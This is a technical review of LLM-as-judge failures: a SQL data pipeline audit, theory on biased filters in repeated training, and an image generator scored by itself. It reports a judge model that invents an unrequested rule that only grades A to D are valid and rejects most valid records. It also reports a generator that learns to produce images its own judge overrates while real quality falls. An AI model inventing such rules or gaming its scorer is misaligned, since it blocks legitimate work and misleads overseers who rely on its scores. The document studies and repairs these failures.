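The judges of student feedback mostly let bad comments through, but *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) describes a judge that rejected good data. The judge was already in production use when the audit began. Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Public tests of these systems do not cover a company's private data, so Liu and colleagues built SynCA, a pipeline that writes questions and matching queries about a table of telecom customers. The table has 604,146 synthetic rows and 43 columns, and it keeps the awkward features of the real data, such as unusual category codes and mostly empty columns.

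### Four stages and a flag

Models do all the work in SynCA:

1. GPT-5.4 writes a question at a chosen level of difficulty.
2. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write a query to answer it. The pipeline accepts the question if at least two of the queries return the same values.
3. If the queries disagree, the models debate for up to two rounds. The OpenAI model o1 then classifies any case that remains unsettled as ambiguous or unanswerable.
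4. The final judge was originally GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It reads the description of the table, the question, the query and the first ten rows of the result. It then labels the query faithful to the question, faithful with a minor issue, or unfaithful.

The agreement and debate stages dropped 116 of 1,598 records and accepted the other 1,482. The final judge flagged some of the accepted pairs as "unfaithful" but removed none, so the 1,482 include the flagged pairs.

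The flag mattered later because SynCA's output gates an internal tool that about 30 people use each day, feeds a continuous test of language models, and supplies data for fine-tuning in-house models. Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty judge distorts both the acceptance rates that product users see and the choice of training data. They do not report how many good pairs the flag kept out of training.

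### Why κ was 0.04 in one sample and 0.42 in another

The audit began because analysts who reviewed flagged records kept finding plausible queries among them, and the judge's objections did not hold up. Two of the authors then labelled 234 records, most of them flagged. Counting minor issues as acceptable, the results were:

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 148 | 36 | 184 |
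| Not flagged | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Total | 192 | 42 | 234 |

The judge flagged 77% of the valid records, and its agreement with people was barely above chance (κ = 0.04). Discarding everything it flagged would have lost those valid records and only reduced the invalid share from 18% to 12%.

The audit's main weakness is that the people who ran it also wrote these labels. An outside annotator who saw neither the original labels nor the models' verdicts relabelled all 234 records and agreed on 95.7% of them (κ = 0.85). Even if all ten disagreements turned false flags into correct ones, the judge would still have wrongly flagged about 76% of the valid records, so the basic finding holds, at least for this one table.

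The sample was deliberately enriched with flagged records, which make up 79% of it, so 77% is not the judge's error rate in ordinary use. Medical researchers face the same problem when they mostly examine patients who have already tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Doctors take a biopsy from 75 of the 100 patients with an abnormal scan, but from only 40 of the 400 with a normal one. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan appears to detect 91% of cancers and to clear 58% of healthy people. Weighting each group by its true size lowers the first figure to 57% and raises the second to 91%.

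Liu and colleagues also labelled 200 further records that they describe as uniformly random. On these, the judge reached κ = 0.42 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.58). The paper doesn't report the judge's error rates on this sample, but κ limits what they could be. The judge would have flagged about 27% of the valid records if it missed invalid ones as rarely as before, or about 9% if it missed half of them, both far below 77%.

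An enriched sample collects many possible errors with little labelling, so it is good for finding out what goes wrong and comparing judges on hard cases. It cannot show how common the errors are. A random sample can, but it contains few examples of anything rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates this with a pool of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 defects gives a much steadier rate, but any overall figure must weight each group by its real share.

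The random sample showed that the judge was mediocre, but it contained few errors from which to work out why. The enriched sample alone would have made the judge look useless even on routine records.

Reweighting by the judge's flags would not reconcile the two results, because with the counts in the table above, κ for the whole dataset would stay below about 0.1 however many records the judge had flagged. The 234 records were probably harder than other records with the same verdict. Only two of the three query-writing models had agreed on 53% of them, compared with about 41% across the dataset.

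Enrichment does not always lower κ. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), where a model classified people's written answers, κ was lower on the 100 random responses than on the full sample of 200. Only 9 to 13 of the random responses were positive, and κ tends to fall when one category is rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) notes that κ can fall for this reason even when a classifier handles the rare category well. In SynCA, both samples were about 82% valid, so the share of valid records cannot explain the gap.

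### How good the accepted data was

The 200-record sample also gave an estimate of overall quality. By then Liu and colleagues had a better judge, the open model Qwen3.6-27B. All 160 records that Qwen passed were valid, and 36 of the 40 that it flagged were invalid. Across the pool of records outside the enriched sample, Qwen passed 89.6% and flagged 10.4%. The estimated valid share of that pool is therefore

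0.896 × 1.00 + 0.104 × 0.10 = 0.906

or about 90.6%. Qwen's own count of fully faithful records in the whole dataset was lower, at 84.3%, mainly because it leaves out minor issues. The 90.6% leaves out the 234 enriched records, of which 82% were valid. Including them brings the estimate for all 1,482 pairs to about 89%.

Qwen flagged 20% of the sample but only 10.4% of the pool. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance in a simple random sample, so the sample seems to include extra doubtful records. The quality estimate is weighted to correct for this, but the κ of 0.42 is not, so it only approximates the agreement to expect in ordinary use.

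About one pair in nine was thus still invalid after the agreement and debate stages. Two queries with different meanings can return the same rows from one database, so matching results don't prove that the queries are equivalent. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) altered the reference queries of a public benchmark in ways that changed the result on at least one other database. About 7% of these changes did not affect the result on the benchmark's own databases. Such accidental matches should be rarer in a table as large as SynCA's, but the models can also agree because they misread a question in the same way.

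### An invented list of grades

Liu and colleagues attribute 66% of the 148 false flags to an error they call "grade hallucination". A column of income grades contains the codes A to D, E for "other", z for "not provided", and empty entries. When the ten-row preview showed an E, a z or an empty entry, the judge treated A to D as the only permitted grades and flagged the query for including invalid ones, though the questions did not exclude those rows. In many of the other false flags, the judge similarly rejected queries for lacking a row limit or special handling of empty values that the question did not mention.

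The 66% figure is rough. Liu and colleagues sorted the judge's explanations by searching for typical phrases, and their second coder was GPT-4o mini, the model whose mistakes they were sorting. It assigned the same cause to 68% of the cases they had attributed to invented grades. Agreement on whether invented grades had caused a false flag was only moderate (κ = 0.47).

An invented rule can do more harm than the same number of random rejections because it rejects one kind of record. Liu and colleagues had deliberately kept the odd codes in the table because real data contains them. Filtering with this judge would have removed many examples of those codes from the training set, and a model trained on the rest would have had less training on them.

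### Changing the prompt and changing the judge

Liu and colleagues tried four new prompts for GPT-4o mini and tested each on the enriched sample. The last row of the table shows a newer model with the original prompt.

| Judge and prompt | Valid records flagged | Invalid records missed | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, original prompt | 77% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Reason step by step | 4% | 71% | 0.32 |
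| Explicit definition of "unfaithful" | 11% | 58% | 0.33 |
| No preview of the result | 7% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Flag only a breach of a stated condition | 7% | 74% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, original prompt | 5% | 36% | 0.63 |

The new prompts mostly fixed the invented grades. Without the preview, for example, the judge passed 93 of the 98 valid queries it had flagged for that reason. But every new prompt made the judge miss most of the invalid records.

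This suggests that the original judge was never good at finding faults. It caught 86% of the invalid records because it flagged nearly four fifths of all records. Its sensitivity exceeded its false-acceptance rate by only 0.09 with the original prompt and by 0.33 with the best new one, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4 mini. Some untried prompt might do better, but four reasonable attempts all did much worse than changing the model.

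In their larger comparison of judge designs, Vaugrante and Hagendorff likewise found that the choice of model mattered most. Detailed prompts made their judges stricter, but the new prompts in SynCA made GPT-4o mini more lenient. A developer therefore cannot assume that a longer prompt will change a judge's strictness in a particular direction.

Two other replacements, Qwen and Claude Opus 4.7, did better than GPT-5.4 mini. They reached κ = 0.72 and 0.71 on the enriched sample, and 0.94 and 0.93 on the 200-record sample, where GPT-5.4 mini reached 0.67. Depending on the prompt, Qwen's κ ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 and Opus's from 0.64 to 0.79, with overlapping margins of error. Both scored lowest without the preview, so the preview may slightly help stronger judges even though it misled the weak one.

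Qwen, running on rented hardware, cost about $0.10 per 1,000 questions, compared with $0.40 for GPT-4o mini and $30 for Opus. Qwen was therefore both better and cheaper than the judge it replaced. It is still unclear whether Qwen is as good as Opus. The authors labelled 96 records on which the two disagreed, and sided with Qwen on 57 and Opus on 39, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

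Qwen and Opus also agreed on 95.5% of 1,241 records outside the enriched sample. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings carry over to those records, but the support is weak because models can make the same mistakes. The human labels on the 200-record sample are much better evidence.

### When an extra judge helps

Combining GPT-4o mini with GPT-5.4 mini did not help. Flagging a record only when both judges flagged it gave κ = 0.57, compared with 0.63 for GPT-5.4 mini alone, although a drop of that size could be due to chance. Flagging a record when either judge flagged it gave 0.07. The two judges disagreed on 154 of the 234 records, and GPT-5.4 mini was right on 142 of those.

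Liu and colleagues propose a test to run before adding a judge to a panel:

- **Agreement with people.** The new judge's κ, measured on human labels from the same domain, should be clearly above zero.
- **Disagreements with the other judges.** If one judge is nearly always right when two disagree, as in the split of 142 to 12, the other mostly adds noise. A more even split suggests hard cases on which another opinion may be useful. GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen, for example, disagreed on 19 records and split them 12 to 7.

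The test is cheap and sensible, but it cannot detect errors that the judges share.

GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen and Opus passed the test and formed a panel. Under unanimity routing, the pipeline accepted a verdict when all three models agreed, and a person decided the other cases. The panel settled 89.7% of the enriched sample (210 of 234 records) and reached κ = 0.79 on those records.

The panel's score of 0.79 is not comparable with the others because it covers only the 210 records on which all three judges agreed, while the others cover all 234. Qwen alone would also score 0.79 on those 210, since its verdicts there match the panel's. When the same three judges decided every record by majority vote, they scored 0.73, hardly better than Qwen's 0.72. The panel's benefit comes from identifying the remaining 24 records, about a tenth of the total, for people to check.

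The comparison can be misleading. Adding a fourth judge, GPT-4o mini, raised κ to 0.83, the highest of any of these combinations, even though it was by far the worst judge. But the four agreed on only 29% of the records, so people would have had to review the other 71%.

Routing also misses some errors. The reported scores imply that about 10 of the panel's 210 unanimous verdicts were wrong, and no person would have seen those records. Running all three judges costs about $31 per 1,000 questions before any human labour, so Liu and colleagues reserve the panel for high-stakes work and use Qwen alone for routine records.

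A unanimity rule can also let any judge veto a record, with no person involved. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested panels of one to six open models on 492 SQL queries and accepted a query only if every member approved. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries but rejected more correct ones, and panels with weaker members tended to do worst. A veto makes sense when accepting a bad query does much more harm than losing a good one. In SynCA, it would have made the main problem worse. Flagging a record when either of two judges objects is the same rule, and it produced the κ of 0.07.

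### The same audit applied to expert answers

Liu and colleagues also used their judges to check data written by people. BIRD is a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark with reference queries written by human experts. Its development set includes 106 questions about banking (BIRD-financial), and the reference queries for 65 of them were flagged by at least one of the four judges. Two authors examined these 65 and classed 27 as genuine errors, 16 as ambiguous questions and 22 as false alarms. One faulty query searches for 20 August 1997 although the question gives 2 September 1998. An outside annotator, who did not see the authors' labels, confirmed 23 of the 27 errors. This puts the candidate error rate between 21.7% (23 of 106) and 25.5% (27 of 106).

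Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024) had already checked the same 106 questions by hand in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* and found a similar number of incorrect queries, 22. The judges and the earlier audit may not have flagged the same queries, but the similar totals make it more believable that the judges had found real faults. Audits of other parts of BIRD report higher rates, partly because they define errors more broadly. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) found 34% of 200 random items faulty, and *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 52.8% in a 498-item subset.

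The authors classified only the flagged queries, so the count omits any errors among the other 41. If there are any, all four judges missed them, and the judges' true detection rates are lower than the measured ones. Qwen's measured rate was 85%, or 23 of the 27 known errors.

GPT-4o mini behaved very differently on this benchmark, flagging only 20% of the queries, the smallest share of any judge, and missing about half of the known errors. GPT-5.4 mini became stricter, and its rate of false flags rose from 4.7% on the enriched SynCA sample to 17.0%. Fuller column descriptions reduced that to 11.3%, probably because many of BIRD-financial's columns have opaque names such as "A3". But on four databases with plain English column names from Spider, another benchmark, fuller descriptions raised GPT-4o mini's false flags from 11.0% to 15.9%. A judge's strictness on one database is a poor guide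 to its strictness on another, and Liu and colleagues now repeat the human check whenever the database's structure or the judge's version changes.

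## What repeated training on filtered data converges to

The pipelines described so far filter a dataset once and then use it. A developer can also repeat the cycle by training a model on the accepted items, having it generate the next batch, filtering that batch with the same judge, and training again. The judge's mistakes then affect what the model generates next, so a small but consistent error can add up over many rounds.

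### Model collapse and the case for filtering

Even without a judge, a model gets worse when developers repeatedly train it on its own output or that of its predecessors. This decline is called model collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews the simplest case, a bell curve. A program estimates the average and spread of some data, draws new points from the resulting curve, discards the old data and estimates again from the new points. Chance errors in the estimated spread compound from round to round until the spread shrinks to zero and every output is the same. Keeping all the earlier data, including the original real data, prevents this. With 200 new points per round, about 99% of the original variance remains on average, however many rounds follow, according to a formula the paper cites.

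Filtering is the other common remedy, and the filter need not be perfect. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a task with two possible labels, where the generator supplies the labels and gets some of them wrong. With unlimited data, a model trained on the accepted items learns the correct rule if the invalid share of candidates, 1 − θ, is below

p* = s / (s + f)

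and learns the exact opposite if the share is above it. The condition is the same as sθ > f(1 − θ), so the gate must accept more valid items than invalid ones. Without a filter, s and f are both 1 and the limit is 50%. The lenient gate from the first section (s = 0.96, f = 0.75) raises it only to 56%, while the gate in *VisionFoundry* raises it to 97%.

By this standard, even the batch in the first section with 40% invalid items would have been harmless without any filter, which shows how idealised the theory is. A correct majority outweighs the errors only if there is enough data and the errors don't dominate any part of the task.

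Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a model that predicts the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that characterise a matrix). They trained it on 200,000 examples and then trained new models on up to 10 million of its answers. Without a filter, the new models were worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. The new models overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, which here means a filter that accepts every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, but by their own accuracy figures that rate is about 80%. Wrong answers therefore outnumbered correct ones by about two to one in the accepted data. In this experiment, p* ranked the filters well but wasn't a literal threshold.

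In a second experiment, Llama 2 wrote news summaries and different models selected which to keep. Llama 3 writes better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were no more useful for training than random ones. Training on Llama 2's selections from its own output produced a model better than the generator. The two selectors' p* values matched this result, so the measured acceptance rates were a better guide to how useful the selections were than the selector's general ability. Both experiments covered only one round.

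### A judge that is wrong in one direction

The value of p* depends on how many errors a judge makes and ignores their direction. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what a consistently biased judge does over many rounds. Their model works as follows:

1. **The truth.** An outcome y depends on known features x through y = x·β + noise. The true parameter β is unknown.
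2. **The first model.** A standard regression on a limited set of real data gives an initial estimate of β.
3. **Generation.** The model produces new outcomes from its current estimate and adds random noise.
4. **Filtering.** The judge has its own value for the parameter, c, and accepts a point if |y − x·c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ<sub>c</sub>. Here σ<sub>c</sub> is an allowance for noise.
5. **Retraining.** A new regression uses only the accepted points, and the cycle returns to step 3.

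The judge's bias is the distance between its centre and the truth, Δ = ‖β − c‖. A smaller r makes the judge more selective. The judge outputs only yes or no, not c or r.

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, and measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. A few real measurements happen to average 9.5, so the first model generates values around 9.5. The judge is centred on 10.6. A strict version accepts values within 1 of its centre (9.6 to 11.6), and a lenient version accepts values within 2 (8.6 to 12.6). The table applies Yi and colleagues' formulas to this example, assuming batches so large that random variation has no effect. "Accepted" is the share of the current model's output that the judge would accept.

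| Rounds completed | Strict judge: estimate | Accepted | Lenient judge: estimate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.50 | 44% | 9.50 | 81% |
| 1 | 10.30 | 66% | 9.82 | 89% |
| 2 | 10.51 | 68% | 10.03 | 92% |
| 3 | 10.57 | 68% | 10.17 | 93% |
| 5 | 10.60 | 68% | 10.35 | 95% |
| 10 | 10.60 | 68% | 10.53 | 95% |

At first the judge rejects more low values than high ones, so the accepted values have a higher average than the model's output, and the next model learns that higher average. The average stops rising only when the judge rejects as many high values as low ones, which happens at 10.6. The real measurements affect where the process starts but not where it ends.

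With the lenient judge, the estimate is almost exactly right after two rounds and then gets steadily worse. The acceptance rate never falls, so tracking it would not reveal the growing error.

Filtering can still be worthwhile because it reduces variance, which is how much the result depends on chance in the initial sample. If the first measurements had averaged 10.5 instead of 9.5, one round with the strict judge would have given 10.57 instead of 10.30. Filtering shrinks the gap between the two outcomes from 1 to 0.27, but both are now too high. Yi and colleagues' first theorem describes this trade-off by splitting the error after one round into chance variation in the synthetic data, variation left over from the real data, and the judge's bias. Enough synthetic data eliminates the first part and filtering reduces the second, but more data does not reduce the judge's bias.

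Whether one round helps therefore depends on how good the first model was. In the example, the lenient judge reduces the average squared error only if the model started from fewer than about 21 real measurements, and the strict judge only if fewer than about 5. With more data than that, a biased judge can make the model worse.

The second theorem covers the long run. If b<sub>k</sub> is the estimate after k rounds, then

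E‖b<sub>k</sub> − c‖² ≤ ρ<sup>2k</sup> E‖b<sub>0</sub> − c‖² + sampling noise

where ρ is a number below 1 that depends on how strict the judge is. In the example it is 0.29 for the strict judge and 0.77 for the lenient one. The first term always shrinks to zero, and the noise does too if the number of accepted items keeps growing. The estimate then converges to c, the judge's centre, whatever the value of r. Stricter filtering gets it there sooner but does not change the destination. An unbiased judge leads to the truth, a slightly biased one often brings early gains that later stall or reverse, and a badly biased one makes the model worse.

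These results require a judge that rejects values on both sides. Yi and colleagues also show that a rule with only an upper or a lower limit never settles, and the estimate drifts away indefinitely. That could matter for language-model judges, which often apply a minimum score. If longer answers always scored higher, for example, nothing in the filter would stop answers from growing. (This is an inference, and Yi and colleagues did not test it.)

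### Experiments with regressions, digits and summaries

Yi and colleagues first simulated the regression. With 100 real and 800 synthetic points, one round improved the estimate when the judge's bias was small and worsened it when the bias was large, as predicted. They then ran 60 rounds while increasing the synthetic sample from 100 to 5,500 points. With a bias of 1, the estimate converged to the judge's centre, and did so faster when the judge was stricter. With an unbiased judge, filtered training consistently beat unfiltered training.

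The second experiment used images of handwritten digits. The generator, a small image model called a variational autoencoder, started with only 500 real images. The judge was a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, the judge kept the 10% of images of each digit that it scored as most real, and the generator trained on those. Yi and colleagues measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. After 40 rounds, the best filtered model reached an FID of 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality degraded severely.

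The extra information behind this large gain came from the strongest judge, which had trained on all 60,000 real images, including those the generator never saw. With judges trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or even got worse. When the generator also started from all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved on the initial model.

Even with the strongest judge, FID improved quickly and then levelled off. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau to the small initial sample and the judge's tendency to reject digits that are harder to generate.

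A related 50-round experiment also tracked the negative ELBO, a loss that reflects how well the model accounts for real test images (lower is better). The loss fell until about rounds 10 to 15, then rose and ended near 111, compared with 92.12 for the model trained on all the real images. FID kept improving in the later rounds, so the digits looked sharper while the model became a worse description of real handwriting. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more synthetic images each round changed how fast the loss fell at first, but it ended at about the same level in all three cases.

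The third experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Yi and colleagues first trained it on an eighth of a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. In each of 15 rounds, they then had it summarise the training articles, kept the best eighth of its summaries, and retrained it on those. Filtered training improved the summaries for several rounds before the gains levelled off, while unfiltered training made no clear difference.

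However, this experiment used ROUGE-1 instead of a model judge to filter the summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the words each summary shares with one written by a person. The experiment shows that a filter based on human references can improve a language model over several rounds, but it doesn't test whether a biased model judge would pull a language model towards the judge's own centre.

### Why stricter is not always better

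Yi and colleagues' conclusion about strictness relies partly on fixing the number of accepted items in each round, so a strict judge requires more generation but does not reduce the amount of training data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) instead fixes the number of generated items. Its judge accepts an outcome if it lies within a tolerance δ of the true value. Because this judge is centred on the truth, the analysis adds nothing new about bias.

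They found that a tighter tolerance can increase the error when training updates only some of the model's parameters, as developers often do with large language models to save money. The accepted items are more accurate, but there are fewer of them, and errors in the frozen parameters interfere more with the update. In some conditions the total error is lowest at an intermediate tolerance.

Training also works best when the generated answers are moderately random. If the answers hardly vary, the judge mostly accepts those the model already got nearly right, and the model learns little from them. Sheen and Zhou compare this randomness, σ, to the sampling temperature of a language model.

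When all the parameters are trained repeatedly, a stricter filter removes the first model's error faster. If the tolerance δ is small compared with σ, each round reduces the squared error left over from the first model to at most 2(δ/σ)⁴/9 of its previous size, so halving δ divides this bound by 16. Some sampling error remains as long as the batch size stays fixed.

They tested one round on real data, in which people had rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. A simple model trained on 2,048 rated pairs generated 32,000 new ratings, and a filter kept those within a given tolerance of the human rating. The error was again lowest at an intermediate tolerance, although noise in the human ratings may have contributed.

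In practice, the filter's strictness therefore affects how much data is left and which cases it covers, as well as how fast training converges. A stricter filter still cannot remove the judge's bias, as Yi and colleagues found.

### How far this applies to language models

In a linear model, the judge's centre can be compared with the one correct parameter. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single true model. A language-model judge has no obvious centre either. The nearest equivalent is probably the kind of text it accepts most readily, such as the style of its own student models in *Preference Leakage*.

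The regression also can't show a loss of diversity. Its noise level is fixed, so the model can get the average wrong but can't lose variety. Qiao and colleagues studied a model that relearns its spread in each round, with a filter that keeps the points closest to a preferred target. The average again moved to the target, but the spread shrank to zero, even when the training set kept all the earlier data. Stricter selection made it shrink faster. This seems closer to the risk for a language model, which could end up writing only a few kinds of text that the judge approves.

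Evidence from reinforcement learning is more encouraging. In this method, a language model writes several answers to a question, and training makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found in theory that the outcome depends on the sign of s − f. If the judge accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, its errors slow the learning but do not change where it ends. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, they come to dominate. In experiments with Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model writing Python programs, the outcome switched near s − f = 0, as predicted. The lenient gate from the first section has s − f = 0.21, so by this account training with it would be slow but would still lead to correct answers.

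This does not contradict Yi and colleagues, because Rad and colleagues added artificial noise with the same error rate for all wrong answers, whereas a judge with a blind spot accepts one kind of wrong answer more often than others. The same theory describes training as a kind of natural selection, in which answers with above-average rewards spread. If a judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 99% of answers with one particular fault, that fault should spread even though s − f is positive overall. This is an inference from their model that they did not test.

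None of these papers trained a language model for many rounds on data filtered by a biased model judge, so the central prediction is untested in the case that matters most for this report. I expect such a model to shift toward whatever the judge accepts, since training on accepted text must favour it, but I don't expect it to converge exactly as predicted. Most of the pipelines in earlier sections filter only once or twice, so for them the trade-off after one round matters more than the eventual limit. The convergence results also all assume a fixed judge, so they do not cover one that changes while the generator trains.

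### Where human checks would come in

None of this theory models human spot-checks, so their value in such a loop is an inference. In the one-dimensional example, people who labelled values near both limits of the strict judge would find that it rejected good low values and accepted bad high ones. Moving its limits from 9.6 and 11.6 to 9.1 and 11.1 would shift its centre to 10.1 and cut the final error from 0.6 to 0.1. Halving the width of the range or generating more data would leave the error at 0.6. Human labels would therefore help mainly by moving the judge's centre, which requires checking rejected items as well as accepted ones.

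The closest experimental support comes from Qiao and colleagues, who changed the reference data behind a filter while training image generators for 10 rounds. When each filter saw only a skewed set of real images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, choosing images close to the centre of that set gave an FID of 116, worse than the 106 from choosing at random. Combining information from ten such sets, without sharing the images themselves, reduced the FID to 71. On a collection of face photographs, the centre-based filter did better than random choice even with a skewed reference set, with an FID of 87 compared with 96. These references were real images, not human verdicts, but the results fit the idea that a better-placed target helps.

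The timing of a correction probably matters too. In the regression, a late correction works as well as an early one, because the estimate moves to the new centre. A generator that has lost some kinds of output may not recover as easily. Rad and colleagues note that their form of training can only strengthen answers the model still produces, so a corrected judge could not bring back answers the model had stopped producing.

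## An image generator trained on its own scores

The convergence results in the previous section assume a fixed judge. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, compared fixed judges with judges that changed during training. In their experiments, the judge was part of the generator.

### How the model scores its own images

A unified visual generator is a single model that can both create and interpret images. It represents each image as a latent, a compact code that a separate decoder turns into pixels. The part of the model that interprets images can read the latent, so the model can score its own output without decoding it or calling a second model.

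The main generator, Scale-RAE, combines a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 2.4-billion-parameter image component. Chen and Pan trained it by reinforcement learning. At each step, the model generated and scored 12 images for one caption, and training favoured those that scored above average. Each version of the experiment had five runs of 2,000 steps. Training discarded no images, so there was no acceptance gate, but the judge's score similarly affected what the generator learned.

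Chen and Pan varied two features of the judge. The first was what it scored. A semantic judge measured how strongly the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the image matched the caption. A denoising judge added noise to the latent and measured how well the model could recover the original, which is weak evidence of whether the image fits the caption.

The second feature was whether the judge could change. A frozen judge kept the weights it had before training. A shared judge had some weights in common with the generator and used their current values, so it changed as the generator learned. Chen and Pan prevented training from adjusting those weights directly to raise the judge's scores, so the change was only a side effect.

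The outside evaluation averaged the scores of three models that predict which images people prefer (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward). It also included two automated benchmarks of how well images match their prompts, GenEval and DPG-Bench. None of these influenced training in the first set of experiments.

| What the judge scored | Judge's weights | Change in GenEval (points) | Variety of images (original = 1) |
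|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the caption | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Match with the caption | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising confidence | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising confidence | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

### Blind spots in a frozen judge

With the frozen semantic judge, the generator's self-score rose in every run while the outside models' scores fell. GenEval dropped 7.6 points from 49.5, well past the 4-point threshold that Chen and Pan had set in advance. DPG-Bench dropped 3.0 points. The judge had not changed, so the generator must have learned to make images that the judge overrated.

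Those images remained varied and typical of what the original generator could produce, but they had mistakes in their content. In one example a white truck became a van, and in another a cat turned away from the window to face the viewer. A filter for strange or low-quality images would probably have missed these errors.

Training with the denoising judges caused no comparable loss on GenEval, although it made the images much less varied. This suggests that the problem was specific to the semantic score. But the comparison is limited, because the denoising score rose by only about 0.2 during training, compared with 3.79 for the shared semantic judge, and there may have been less for the generator to exploit in the denoising score.

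### Damage to a shared judge

Sharing weights increased the GenEval loss to 9.4 points and the DPG-Bench loss to 3.9. The extra 1.8 points on GenEval do not prove that the judge got worse, so Chen and Pan tested it on 300 pairs of latents fixed before training, each with one latent that matched the prompt and one that did not.

Before training, the judge ranked the better latent higher with probability 0.812, where 0.5 is chance. After training with shared weights, the median across the five runs was 0.630, so the judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance. It did worst on near misses, at 0.585. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812.

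This is good evidence that training damaged the shared judge. All five runs ended between 0.610 and 0.669, and the test items never changed. A developer who watched only the self-score would have seen it rise throughout.

### A frozen judge that went stale

Freezing protected the judge from damage but did not keep it useful. At first, its scores on the generator's output had a rank correlation of 0.76 with those of the outside models. By the end of training, the correlation was 0.18. In the terms of the first section, this is drift caused by a change in the items. (Some of the decline could also be statistical, since a correlation shrinks when the items differ less in quality.)

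The fixed pairs did not reveal this, because the frozen judge ranked them as well as before. A fixed test set can detect a change in the judge, but testing how the judge handles new kinds of output requires fresh samples from the current generator.

Chen and Pan tried to remedy this by updating the judge between five consecutive rounds of 2,000 steps. Each time, the judge labelled a sample of the generator's current images, was trained on those labels and was frozen again. Each update restored some agreement with the outside models, but the agreement soon declined, and its peak fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

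The updates failed because they added new images but no new information about which images were good. If the judge overrated a certain kind of image, its labels repeated that mistake and the next version learned it. The early recoveries suggest that adapting to the new images helped a little, though that is a guess. Chen and Pan did not test updates with outside labels, so the experiment cannot show how much better those would have worked.

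### Locking the judge and adding outside scores

The repair has two main parts. The judge shares weights with the generator for the first 250 steps so that it can adapt to early changes, and a saved copy then does all the scoring. After that, the three outside models score a small share of the images.

Neither locking the judge nor adding outside scores was enough alone. Locking the judge removed 89% of the extra damage from sharing weights, but the outside models' average score still fell by 0.54 standardised units, and Chen and Pan were willing to tolerate a fall of only 0.17. With a shared judge and outside scores for one image in sixteen, the average fell by 0.59. With a locked judge and the same amount of outside scoring, it fell by 0.03.

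They also tried penalising the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. With a shared judge, none of the seven penalty settings both allowed the desired amount of learning and prevented the loss of outside quality. A strong penalty prevented the loss mainly because it kept the generator from learning.

The complete method chooses which images to send out:

1. The locked judge scores every image at four levels of added noise, instead of scoring only the finished latent. An image then has to match its caption at several levels to earn a high total.
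2. The current version of the judge, which is still changing, also scores the finished latent. A large gap between the two versions serves as a warning of drift.
3. In roughly the quarter of steps where recent drift is highest, the outside models score 3 of the 12 images. These are the images that the current judge rates highest relative to the locked one. Three images out of 12 in a quarter of the steps comes to one image in sixteen.
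4. The outside scores replace the self-scores for those three images. They also supply a correction for the other nine.

Chen and Pan tested the repair on Scale-RAE and on Show-o2, a stronger generator with a different design. The table gives GenEval scores out of 100.

| Training method | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.5 | 73.0 |
| Locked judge, no outside scores | 44.9 | 69.4 |
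| Preference models score every image | 51.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores every image | 56.0 | 76.8 |
| Locked judge, 1 in 16 scored outside | 54.4 | 75.5 |
| Same, with four noise levels | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| Complete method, 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 |
| Complete method, 1 in 32 | 57.5 | 77.4 |

On both generators, the complete method did better than having Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate vision-language model, score how well every image matched its caption. The DPG-Bench results also favored the complete method. A training step took 2.91 seconds with the complete method and 10.38 seconds when Qwen scored every image.

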